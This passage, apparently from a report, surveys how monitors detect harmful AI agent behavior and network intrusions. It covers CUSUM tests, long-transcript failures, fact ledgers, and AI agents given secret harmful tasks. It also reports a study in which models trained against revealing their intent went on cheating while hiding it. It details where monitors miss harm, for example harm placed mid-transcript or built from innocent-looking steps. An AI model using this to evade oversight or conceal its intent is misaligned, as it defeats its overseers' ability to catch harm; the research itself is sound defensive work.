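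Wald's test assumes that a run is either harmful throughout or harmless throughout. If an agent behaves well for 3,000 actions and then does something harmful, the test will have cleared the run long before. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with changes partway through. After each action t, the monitor updates a sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the suspicion score of the action, and k is an allowance between the typical scores of ordinary and harmful actions. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. Ordinary actions lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long stretch of good behavior can't offset harmful actions that come later.

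In the following example, a monitor scores actions from 0 to 10 and would flag any single action that scores 7 or more. The allowance k is 3, the threshold h is 9, and the harm begins at action 5.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

No action scores 7, but the sum reaches 9 at action 9, four actions after the harm began. If h were 5, the alarm would come at action 7, but three slightly odd actions in a row could then trigger a false alarm. For an agent that sleeps and wakes, the monitor could carry the sum over from one waking stretch to the next and so detect drift that no single transcript shows.

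*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with simulated random data. The average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

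When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

ln(1/α) / D

where α is the rate of false alarms per observation and D is the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. Under standard assumptions, no method can do much better than this. If the scores follow a bell curve and harm raises their average, D is half the square of the increase, measured in standard deviations. For the company's 20 million actions a day, the formula gives these delays:

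| Increase in average score | Delay at 20 false alarms a day | Delay at 2 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 actions | 32 actions |
| 0.5 | 111 actions | 129 actions |
| 0.1 | 2,800 actions | 3,200 actions |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten adds only about 17% to the delay, which is well worth it for a team that can review few alerts. A weaker signal has a much larger effect, because halving the increase in the average score quadruples the delay. The harm must also last through the delay to be detected. A monitor can therefore also apply a simple threshold to each action, which is better for catching a single conspicuous act. Xie and colleagues note that this kind of rule has the best chance of raising an alarm at the moment of the change.

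### Sequential tests on AI agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applied a sequential test to AI agents and to a model that reasons step by step. Another model scores each step, and the test estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a run that will fail than in one that will succeed. On one set of questions, with an allowed false alarm rate of 40%, the test caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. Using the raw scores instead caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. These failures were wrong answers, and *E-valuator* leaves unsafe runs to future work. A 31% false alarm rate would also be unworkable at the company, where it would mean about 310 false alerts a day.

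Schirmer and colleagues compared *E-valuator*, a sequential test, with a single, carefully chosen threshold. *E-valuator* caught more of the wrong mathematical solutions, but the threshold raised alarms earlier. The quality of the scores mattered more than which rule was used. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors that used a separate scoring model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those that used the original model's confidence caught about 50%.

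*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested CUSUM on agents that got stuck in loops, drifted from their goals or received corrupted data. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict each step, then adds up its prediction errors as a run proceeds. It caught more failures than a method that judged each step separately, by 9 percentage points when the run ended within three steps of the failure's start and by 40 points when it continued for nine or more. But on a collection of runs from another project, where 61% of failures ended within three steps, it caught only 5% of them when false alarms were limited to 5%.

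The main objection is that an agent's actions are neither independent nor stable over time. If the twelve unneeded files in the earlier example were all in one folder that the agent opened by mistake, they may count as only one piece of evidence and multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 130.

Normal behavior also changes between phases of a task and between models. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic CUSUM methods need a known or simple description of normal data, which is impractical for generative AI. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing whether each step is unusual given the steps before it, and warns that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn or drift.

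The experiments support this objection. When Dubey set up the monitor on one small model and used it on another, it did little better than guessing and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Once refitted on the second model, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one 89% of the time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure with conversations. CUSUM settings developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third. In ordinary conversations, performance started to decline at the first turn, so there was no stable stretch to use as a baseline.

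Dependence between actions is easier to handle than instability. As with a simpler threshold, a company can set h so that the sum reaches it in only 1% of complete, harmless runs, including any clusters of odd actions in them. Sadhuka and colleagues set their threshold similarly, and their formula implies that the company would need at least 299 labelled runs to be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 1%, which is another form of the rule of three. If the random part of the company's sample were 50 runs a day, it could supply those runs in about six days. A limit of one in a thousand would take about 60 days, and the company would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

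## Tests of AI monitors on long transcripts

The earlier calculations used invented figures for recall and false positives. To measure real ones, researchers need transcripts known to be harmful, and because few exist, they make their own. Some add a harmful action to the record of an ordinary run. Others give an agent a secret second task and keep the runs where it completes that task. A language model then reads these transcripts along with harmless ones and gives each a verdict or a suspicion score.

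Testers can then compare monitors by their recall at a fixed false positive rate, as Pramod and colleagues do. Some studies instead summarize performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor with a high AUC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rates a company can tolerate.

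### Misses in long transcripts

Most tests of agent monitors have used transcripts of under 100,000 tokens, though coding agents often produce transcripts of 500,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger measured how the extra length affects monitors' performance. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since succeeded by newer models, and adjusted the instructions for each until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. The monitors answered only yes or no, and Martin and Roger did not measure the false positive rate precisely, so their results are better for comparing one model at different lengths than for comparing models.

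One of their two tests used obvious harm. They took a real coding session and altered one of the agent's commands so that it also sent the user's data to an outside address, or downloaded and ran an unknown program. For the other, subtler test, they took runs in which an agent disables a firewall, from a collection called MonitorBench, and surrounded them with harmless coding work.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the models missed the subtler harm 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. For a monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions in short transcripts, doubling the misses cuts recall from 90% to 80%. Only a monitor that missed at most about 3% could have a thirtyfold increase, so a nearly perfect score on short transcripts is little assurance about long ones. In long transcripts, every model sometimes missed even the obvious harm.

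Monitors had the most trouble finding harm in the middle of a transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall run and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of cases. Recall fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. More reasoning usually raised recall, but Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget when given one, and extra reasoning didn't raise GPT-5.4's recall on firewall runs that came after harmless work.

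Martin and Roger also ran the monitor at several points in a run, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks raised recall, because one of them was then likely to come soon after the harmful action. But this is expensive. To check a run of 800,000 tokens at twenty evenly spaced points, the monitor would read 8.4 million tokens. More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. With a 2% false alarm rate per check, about a third of harmless runs would be flagged at least once in twenty checks if the errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower because the checks share so much text.

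Reminding the monitor of its task after every tool call costs much less. The reminders helped the monitor catch the obvious harm, but not the firewall runs when they had 300,000 tokens of other work on each side.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) helped even less. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts with planted one-line harms. It got much better at finding very similar harms but showed no clear gain on the firewall runs. They also trained it on invented logs of company spending, along with rules about whose purchases needed approval. This training helped slightly with the obvious harm and made the model worse on the firewall runs.

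Longer inputs also make models worse at tasks other than judging harm. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that this happens even when models only have to copy out a series of repeated words. Some monitors are affected more than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their short-session results predicted this, so a company has to test its own monitor at the lengths its agents reach.

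### False suspicion

A long transcript can also make a monitor too suspicious. In the Carnegie Mellon University study *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much the user owes friends, and pays them. The task comes from SHADE-Arena, a widely used set of tests in which some agents have a secret harmful task. They lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding searches of files and emails, and planted four kinds of harm: a payment to a slightly wrong address, a payment to the wrong person, several payments that together broke a limit, and a payment from a budget the user had ruled out.

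Each harmful run had a harmless version that was identical except for the planted harm. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated how suspicious each run was on a scale from 1 to 5. Above 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful and harmless runs almost the same average score. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, harmless runs could score higher than harmful ones. When that happens, changing the score threshold for flagging runs doesn't help, because any threshold that catches the harmful runs also flags at least as many harmless ones.

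Some monitors also refused to assess runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 80% to 100% of the runs with split payments, depending on their length, often because it mistook the request for one seeking help with money laundering. A monitoring system has to treat a refusal as a missing check. If it records a refusal as "no alert", the runs that look most criminal can go unchecked without anyone noticing.

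### How one weakness can produce both errors

Martin and Roger found that monitors were not suspicious enough of long transcripts, while Yang and colleagues found that they were too suspicious. A monitor that loses track of the facts can make either error. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives a simple model of a reader who uses a long log to decide whether to approve a request. The reader keeps track of the relevant events with probability σ, which falls as the log grows. In the simplest version, σ = e^(−T/τ), where T is the number of lines and τ is a constant for that reader. Once the reader has lost track, the score no longer depends on the right answer.

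For a monitor, let g be the chance that it raises an alert after losing track, and let r and f be its recall and false positive rate while it still has the facts straight. Then:

recall = σ × r + (1 − σ) × g

false positive rate = σ × f + (1 − σ) × g

Suppose r is 95%, f is 1%, and the transcript is so long that σ has fallen to 30%.

| After losing track, the monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
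|---|---|---|
| Rarely raises an alert (g = 1%) | 29% | 1% |
| Often raises an alert (g = 60%) | 71% | 42% |

The difference between recall and the false positive rate is 28 percentage points in both rows, down from 94, and the rows differ only in the kind of error. Martin and Roger had adjusted their monitors to raise few false alarms, so facts the monitors lost track of would lead to misses. Yang and colleagues did not limit false alarms, and they argue that a model that cannot keep track of a transcript tends to flag it as suspicious.

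This model can shrink the gap to zero but cannot reverse it, so it doesn't fully explain why harmless runs scored higher. Chance may be part of the reason, since Yang and colleagues had only 20 runs for each combination of length and position.

### Giving the monitor less to read at once

The simplest design is to have the monitor read the whole run in one go. In principle, it can then detect all three shapes of harm, because it has all the evidence, but the results above show how unreliable it becomes as runs get longer. The alternatives split the run into parts or condense it.

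A monitor can read a long run in separate windows. A run of 800,000 tokens makes 32 windows of 25,000 tokens, and reading them all takes about as many tokens as reading the run once. Because monitors do better on short transcripts, this should recover much of the lost recall for a single conspicuous act. But with a false positive rate of 2% per window, 48% of harmless runs would be flagged if the errors were independent. Keeping the rate at 2% per run would require 0.06% per window. Reading in windows is also a poor way to detect chains of actions. If the agent copies the customer table in the third window and uploads its test folder in the twentieth, the monitor never sees both steps in one reading.

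Running summaries carry notes from one window of the transcript to the next. The best evidence for them comes from tests of agents rather than monitors. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), an agent had to combine 120 numbers scattered through a long task. Agents that updated a running total at each step succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, while those that worked from the full history at the end succeeded in 7 of 30. Agents that kept the total in a compact record maintained by a program were about as accurate as agents that also carried the full history, and cost $1.77 per run instead of $7.63. A running summary accumulates evidence in words, as a cumulative sum does with scores, and it suits harm that builds up, such as many small payments. However, the monitor may leave out a fact whose importance only becomes clear later.

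Some monitors, such as MAGE, already keep a fixed-size memory in which they collect safety-relevant information as the agent works. *TRACE* (2026) treats MAGE as the closest competing method to its own, which compresses a run into a model's internal representations instead of words.

Another system, TRACE, by Mittapalli and colleagues, goes back to the original record. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes it as a loop of triage, inspection and judgment that looks for hidden malicious behavior in long SHADE-Arena runs. As the names suggest, triage picks out what deserves a closer look, inspection gathers evidence about it, and judgment determines whether the evidence amounts to harm. Repeating the loop lets a suspicion about one action guide the search for related ones.

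*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) gives an example of such selective reading. Four agents handle a company's security alerts, and a fraudulent email persuades them to approve its sender. A first stage picks out the change to the list of approved senders from a mostly routine record. A language model then traces that change back to the email and blocks it before the system releases any mail.

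The amount of careful reading depends on how many actions the first stage selects. If it selects 200 of 20,000 actions and the inspector reads 2,000 tokens around each, the inspector reads 400,000 tokens in total. The design suits conspicuous actions and chains of actions in which at least one is conspicuous. It is weak at catching omissions, such as a missing request for approval, because there is no action for the first stage to select.

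### Ledgers of facts

Yang and colleagues restored most of the lost gap with a ledger, a list of the relevant facts in neutral terms. One model read the whole run and wrote the ledger, and another judged only the ledger. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, the average gap rose from about 0 to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of harm. The neutral wording also prevented the refusals, although it sometimes hid what was wrong with a series of payments. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder kinds of harm.

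That ledger was specific to each kind of harm. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested one that a company could reuse for rules it had not yet thought of. A writer model reads the run once, without seeing any rules, and lists every action in the ledger with its recipients, amounts and results. A reader model later checks each rule against the ledger alone. The test covered 900 runs, 300 from each of SHADE-Arena and two customer-service benchmarks, and used a small model with 12 billion parameters for both jobs.

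The ledger was significantly more accurate than rereading the run with the same model on four of eight groups of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four. It did especially well on SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. Its AUC on those rules was 0.777, compared with 0.706 for rereading with the same model and 0.713 for rereading with a model more than twice the size. When the false positive rate was limited to 10%, the ledger caught 60% of violations and the larger model caught 45%. A 10% rate would still mean about 100 false alarms a day at the company with 1,000 runs.

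Checking one SHADE-Arena run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 when rereading the run for each rule. For a single rule, the ledger used slightly more tokens, so it saves tokens only when there are two or more rules.

The longer the run, the more this matters. The following table estimates how many tokens different designs would have to read in a run of 800,000 tokens, if each rule requires a separate check:

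| Design | One rule | Eight rules |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole run | 0.8 million | 6.4 million |
| The whole history so far, at 20 points | 8.4 million | 67 million |
| 32 separate windows | 0.8 million | 6.4 million |
| 32 windows with a running summary of 2,000 tokens | 0.9 million | 6.9 million |
| A ledger of 32,000 tokens | 0.8 million | 1.1 million |

A company could also check several rules in one reading, which removes most of the ledger's advantage. Nagarajan and colleagues found that when one request covered ten rules, rereading was about as accurate as the ledger and cost about the same.

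The ledger length in the table is scaled up from Nagarajan and colleagues' ledger, which aimed for about 1,100 tokens when the typical SHADE-Arena run had 28,000. At 32,000 tokens, the ledger is as long as the transcripts on which Yang and colleagues' monitors began to fail. A model that reads 800,000 tokens to write the ledger may also lose track, just as a monitor does. Writing it one window of the transcript at a time might solve this, but Nagarajan and colleagues did not test runs that long.

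Ledgers help detect chains and some omissions. If a rule requires a manager's approval for each order, a reader can compare the orders with the approvals. A reviewer could detect the drift in Prakash's stock-ordering example this way. But if a ledger leaves out a detail, later checks that rely on the ledger can't use it. One ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and lost an amount needed to check a spending rule.

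Ledgers did worse than rereading when the evidence was in the text of messages, long file contents or command outputs. On runs where agents operated a computer, the ledger's AUC was 0.770, against 0.896 for rereading with the same model. This seriously limits the use of ledgers for coding agents, whose transcripts are mostly made up of such material. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the full record and having a person read it before any serious decision.

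### Predicting harm from an unfinished run

All of these designs can review a finished run, but a live monitor would ideally raise the alarm before any harm occurs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this, and is the clearest test of chains in any of these studies. It has 1,000 sequences of actions in areas such as university admissions, cybersecurity and contract law, half of which lead to an unethical act. The monitor is given only the steps before that act, each of which looks defensible on its own, and has to predict how the sequence ends.

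People achieved an F1 score of 0.907 on a sample. The open model Gemma3-27B scored 0.839, and specialized safety models scored between 0.175 and 0.261. Because half the sequences are harmful, a monitor that flagged every sequence would score 0.667. The smallest model got exactly that score in all five areas, so its score probably doesn't reflect any ability to tell harmful sequences from harmless ones. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3.

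Turning on a model's reasoning mode generally lowered its score here, by 0.208 for one of the larger models, whereas reasoning usually helped Martin and Roger's monitors. The tasks may explain the difference. A careful reader of Martin and Roger's transcripts can find a firewall command, but when every visible step has an innocent explanation, as in this test, a model that reasons at length may end up accepting each explanation.

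*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on the internal activity of a small language model as it reads a run. The monitor updates its risk estimate after every step. On four benchmarks, it identified 92% to 97% of unsafe runs once they were complete, but flagged only 32% to 62% of them before the end.

Like recall, early detection rates can be misleading. On one benchmark, an untrained model that flagged every run, safe or not, gave early warnings in 54% of unsafe runs, more than the 48% that Li and colleagues achieved with the same underlying model.

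### Tuning a monitor

Since real examples of sabotage are scarce, a company may want to develop its monitors on invented ones. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They had language models write or simulate 2,000 runs, half of them harmful, and used these to choose among 15 sets of monitor instructions and three models. They then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents used real software in five settings, such as managing servers and handling bank transfers. Programs, not language models, checked whether the agent had completed its harmful task.

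The choices carried over. Storf and colleagues measured a monitor's average recall across false positive rates from 0 to 20%. Guessing scores 0.1 on this measure, and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866. These scores are encouraging, but recall would be lower than the average at a false positive rate of 1%, which is the rate that the company able to review ten alerts a day could handle.

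Rewriting the monitors' instructions to fix particular mistakes, by hand or automatically, mostly left results unchanged or made them worse, because the monitors adapted to quirks of the invented runs. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, also did not significantly improve on choosing good instructions. Choosing and refining the instructions on 1,000 runs from the test settings gave a score of only 0.81, which suggests that unrealistic training data was not the main obstacle.

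The invented runs were short, typically 4,500 tokens in one set and 22,000 in the other, so a monitor tuned this way still needs testing on long transcripts. Storf and colleagues also left out the roughly half of runs in which an agent attempted its harmful task and failed, though a company would want to know about those too.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 models as monitors, before any tuning, on 3,010 samples that pair each example of misbehavior with a harmless counterpart. Most samples were answers, code or reasoning, not long agent runs. Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false-alarm rate. Requiring a monitor to quote evidence reduced its misses on open safety violations but made false alarms much more common.

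Part of this trade-off depends on each model's threshold for flagging a case, which a company can change. Telling harmful cases from harmless ones is a separate ability, and a low miss rate doesn't prove that a model has it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows the difference with recent models that reviewed correct and incorrect work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the incorrect work, against 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it also rejected 58% of the correct work, against 8% for Opus 5.5. Because GPT-6 Astra rejected correct and incorrect work at almost the same rate, its verdicts were nearly worthless. Mistakes in code are not the same as harmful acts, but these results are a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

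Fine-tuning a monitor to catch one kind of misbehavior can also make it worse at catching another. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, training a small model to spot insecure code cut its miss rate from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of harmless code. But the trained monitor missed 86% of cases in which a model had gamed the goal of a coding task, up from 49% before training. After training on all 153,581 available examples, it still missed 70% of these cases.

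Adding a different monitor may therefore be a better use of effort than tuning an existing one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes an experiment in which three different monitors outperformed three copies of one monitor by a factor of 2.4 with the same amount of computing. This fits the earlier evidence that a second check adds little when it makes the same mistakes as the first.

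### Whether monitors should see the reasoning trace

Storf and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning traces before their monitors read the runs. They argue that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its decision, that training can make traces unreadable, and that future models may not write out their reasoning. But a trace can reveal a purpose that the actions don't. For example, an agent that copies a customer table may be preparing test data or stealing customer data, and its trace may show which.

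Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but hid the intention. They advise against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

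Traces may therefore become less valuable without anyone intending it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, examines how AI systems could become harder to audit and monitor.

A monitor should still use traces. A stated harmful purpose is strong evidence and justifies an alert even when the actions look ordinary, but the absence of one is weak evidence and should not cancel an alert that the actions have raised. Running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record would keep a reassuring explanation in the trace from swaying both. It would also show the company how often the trace changes the monitor's judgment, and whether that varies by model.

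### What planted harm cannot show

Tests with planted harms measure recall only for the kinds of harm that researchers thought to plant. Nearly all of the planted harms here are things an agent does rather than things it gradually stops doing, so the tests provide little evidence about slow drift. Martin and Roger confined each planted harm to a short stretch of the transcript, and they note that harm spread across a whole run could be harder to detect. Monitors also generally do worse when an agent hides its intent.

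Planting can distort the result in either direction. An added command may be unrelated to the work around it, which makes it easier to notice than a real mistake that grew out of the task. But a transcript lengthened by joining unrelated sessions may confuse a monitor more than one long, coherent run would. In Yang and colleagues' longest runs, the added searches made up more than half of the record for three of the four kinds of harm.

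These tests also can't measure a monitor's precision in practice, because harm is far more common in them than in practice. Half of Storf and colleagues' runs were harmful. The false positive rates apply to a company's own runs only if the harmless test runs resemble the company's harmless runs, including its odd but legitimate jobs.

Testing monitors on real cases avoids some of these problems. UK AISI built a monitor to find models that cheat in its evaluations and checked it against cheating that had been found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. The cases found by hand are probably the more noticeable ones, so the monitor's true miss rate could be higher than the measured one. Replaying monitors on the records of known incidents has the same limitation.

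## Finding an intruder's path through a network

Harm that builds up through ordinary-looking steps is hard for an AI monitor to catch because the evidence is scattered across a long record. Network defenders have worked on much the same problem for years. An intruder who gets into a company's network, for instance by tricking an employee into revealing a password, often starts on a computer that holds little of value. In a process called lateral movement, the intruder then collects other people's credentials (passwords and digital keys), logs in to another computer, and repeats these steps until they can reach something worth stealing or sabotaging.

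Each login works because the credentials are genuine, and intruders often use the same remote-access programs as the company's administrators. The log therefore shows a series of permitted logins under several employees' names. An analyst can tell that one person made them all only by following the path from one computer to the next. The reporting-tool agent that sent customer data out of the company left a similar record of ordinary steps.

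### Single logins and whole paths

The simplest detector flags any login with no recent precedent. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) found that this detector would have raised more than 24,000 alerts in 15 months at the file-storage company Dropbox, even with routine automated logins excluded, because employees come back from leave, take a turn on call or need a server they rarely use.

Such a detector can also miss real attacks. In one simulated attack, the intruder starts on the laptop of an employee, Alice, and logs in to a server that Alice sometimes uses. The intruder finds the credentials of Bob, a system administrator, on that server and uses them to log in to a powerful management machine, which Bob sometimes reaches from the same server. Neither login is new. An earlier detector called SAL, which flags rare logins unless they fit a usual pattern for the team and location,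 would have had to raise over 14,000 alerts in 13 months to catch this attack. The full path is much more suspicious than either login alone, because it starts on Alice's laptop and ends in Bob's account.

### How Hopper works

Hopper, the detector that Ho and colleagues built, starts from Dropbox's record of 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines. Nearly all are noise, such as print jobs and servers copying files to each other. Filters reduce them to 3.5 million, or about 4,100 on a typical day.

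The remaining logins form a graph. Each machine is a point, and each login is an arrow from the machine where it started to the machine it reached, labeled with its time and account.

The log does not record which logins belong to the same path, so Hopper infers this next. A login from a server under Bob's account might have been made by Bob or by someone else who was on that server. For each login, Hopper looks for earlier logins to the machine it came from within the previous 24 hours, the longest that a session lasts at Dropbox. It then repeats the search for each login it finds. If the path starts on a laptop, Hopper treats the laptop's owner as the person who made every login in the path.

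Hopper then looks for paths that switch to another user's credentials and reach a machine the starting user had no access to. Intruders usually move through a network because the first victim's account can't reach what they want, so a successful attack path should have both features. Legitimate paths should rarely have both. Hopper has no list of who may use which machine, so it checks whether the starting user has logged in to the machine in the past 30 days or so.

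Sometimes it is certain that the intruder switched to another user's account. In the simulated attack, Bob had not logged in to the server for more than 24 hours, so Hopper inferred that someone else had used his account. Hopper raises an alert on any path with a certain switch that also reaches a machine the starting user had not accessed before.

If Bob had been on the server that day, the last login could have been legitimate. Hopper scores these unclear paths by how rare they are. It measures how often the rarest login before the switch and the rarest login after it have occurred, and on how many days anyone has reached the last machine from the first. For each measure, it calculates the share of past paths that were more common, then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three measures would score 0.92.

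The security team sets a daily alert budget for unclear paths. With a budget of five alerts, Hopper flags a path if it would rank among the 150 most suspicious of the past 30 days.

### Hopper's results

Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its network, so Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated attacks to the record. These started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees and varied in goal and stealth. Dropbox's red team, which attacks the company's own network to test it, supplied one more attack. Ho and colleagues did not look at the red team's data until they had settled Hopper's design.

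| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 327 | False alarms in 396 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 (94.5%) | 3,560 |
| SAL, set to catch as many attacks | 309 (94.5%) | 27,927 |
| SAL, set to raise about as many false alarms | 156 (47.7%) | 3,556 |

Hopper raised about nine false alarms a day. It missed nine attacks because the company's records about a machine were wrong, for example about who owned it. The other nine attacks it missed followed routes that legitimate users also took, and Hopper would have caught them all with a budget of 11 alerts a day for unclear paths. It ranked the red team's attack as the most suspicious path of its day but only the 45th of its month, so with a budget of one such alert a day, or about 30 a month, it would probably have missed the attack.

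Apart from the simulated attacks, the red team's was the only attack in 13 months of alerts, so precision was well below 0.1%. Axelsson's base-rate argument predicts this even for a good detector. But a security team can handle nine alerts a day.

The 94.5% detection rate applies to attacks that fit Hopper's assumptions. Ho and colleagues wrote the simulated attacks, and most had goals that required access the first victim lacked. Dropbox also limits each employee's access to what the job requires. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that where many employees can reach nearly everything, an intruder may never need to switch credentials, and Hopper could miss the attack.

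### The Los Alamos data

Dropbox's logins are private, so many researchers test their detectors on a public record from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes it as 58 days of activity with about 1.65 billion events, 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. A red team attacked the network during this period, and the laboratory labelled some of the team's logins.

Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, retested three widely cited detectors on this data for France's cybersecurity agency. The test period had 369.6 million remote logins, of which 702 were malicious, or one in about 526,000. This base rate is roughly a tenth of Axelsson's.

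The three detectors, Pikachu, Euler and Argus, learn which computers usually connect to each other and rate how unlikely each new connection is. *CyberGFM* (2026) gives the example of someone in human resources logging in as an administrator on the server that manages the whole company's accounts. Euler and Argus also divide the record into periods and learn how the pattern changes from one to the next. But all three score connections one at a time. *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024) argues that this may not uncover the full path of an attack.

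Earlier tests had made the task easier. Some left out every login that used a different protocol from the red team's, and one dropped a random selection of innocent users. Defenders can't do this, because they don't know in advance who is innocent. Larroche put the missing logins back:

| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, retest | Average precision, original | Average precision, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
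| Pikachu | 0.940 | 0.783 | not given | 0.00% |
| Euler | 0.991 | 0.980 | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 0.998 | 0.984 | 32.27% | 0.09% |

Average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall. Argus still ranks a malicious login above a harmless one 98% of the time, but malicious logins are so rare that its average precision is only 0.09%, or about 1,100 alerts for each true one. This is nearly 500 times better than picking logins at random, but far too poor for a security team to use.

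The comparison with Hopper isn't exact, because Argus has to find individual logins while Hopper needs only one alert per attack. The malicious logins in the Los Alamos data all belong to one simulated intrusion, and nearly all started from the same computer, so a detector could miss half of them and still find the intruder. This also makes a good result on this data weak evidence that the detector would find other intruders.

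Larroche also tested the detectors on a simulated network from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Earlier papers had counted every connection from a compromised computer as malicious, about 25,000 in total. Larroche found that 249 of these were part of lateral movement. On those 249, the three detectors did about as well as guessing, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.53, although the original papers had reported 0.89 to nearly 1.

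### Tracing which program caused what

Other detectors use events inside each computer to build a causal graph, also called a provenance graph. Its points are running programs, files and network connections, and its arrows show what acted on what. If a downloaded document starts a program that reads a password file and then contacts an outside address, the graph connects these events, even if hours of other activity separate them.

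Researchers have reported nearly perfect results for such detectors, but often with generous scoring. A manual check of the standard test data in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) found between 41 and 123 malicious items per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines ThreaTrace, a detector that had a precision of 93.8% under its own scoring method. This method counts malicious items up to two steps away from an alarm as correct detections, so 994 alarms produced 12,847 of them. Only seven of the alarms were on items labelled malicious, a precision of 0.7%.

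Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors in a common framework and concluded that none was ready for practical use. A much simpler detector, Velox, matched the best of them while using less time and memory. Velox takes the names of the two items in a single interaction, such as a program and a file, and predicts the kind of interaction. It raises an alarm when the prediction is badly wrong.

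Moon and colleagues later found a flaw in Velox's code that also gave it information about how many connections each item had, so its success doesn't prove that names are enough. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They listed the program names and file paths that appeared during training and flagged anything not on the list. Across four datasets, the list matched or beat the learned detectors they selected on key measures. But on the dataset with the most complete and varied descriptions of events, a richer model was clearly better than the other learned detectors at finding the items involved in an attack.

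These results depend partly on the tests. Bilot and Pasquier point out that much of the harmless activity in the datasets is artificial and that the attacks are conspicuous. A list of familiar names works well when an attacker brings in an unfamiliar program, but it would be much less useful against an intruder who uses the administrators' own programs, or an agent that does harm with its everyday tools.

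### Why laboratory results don't last

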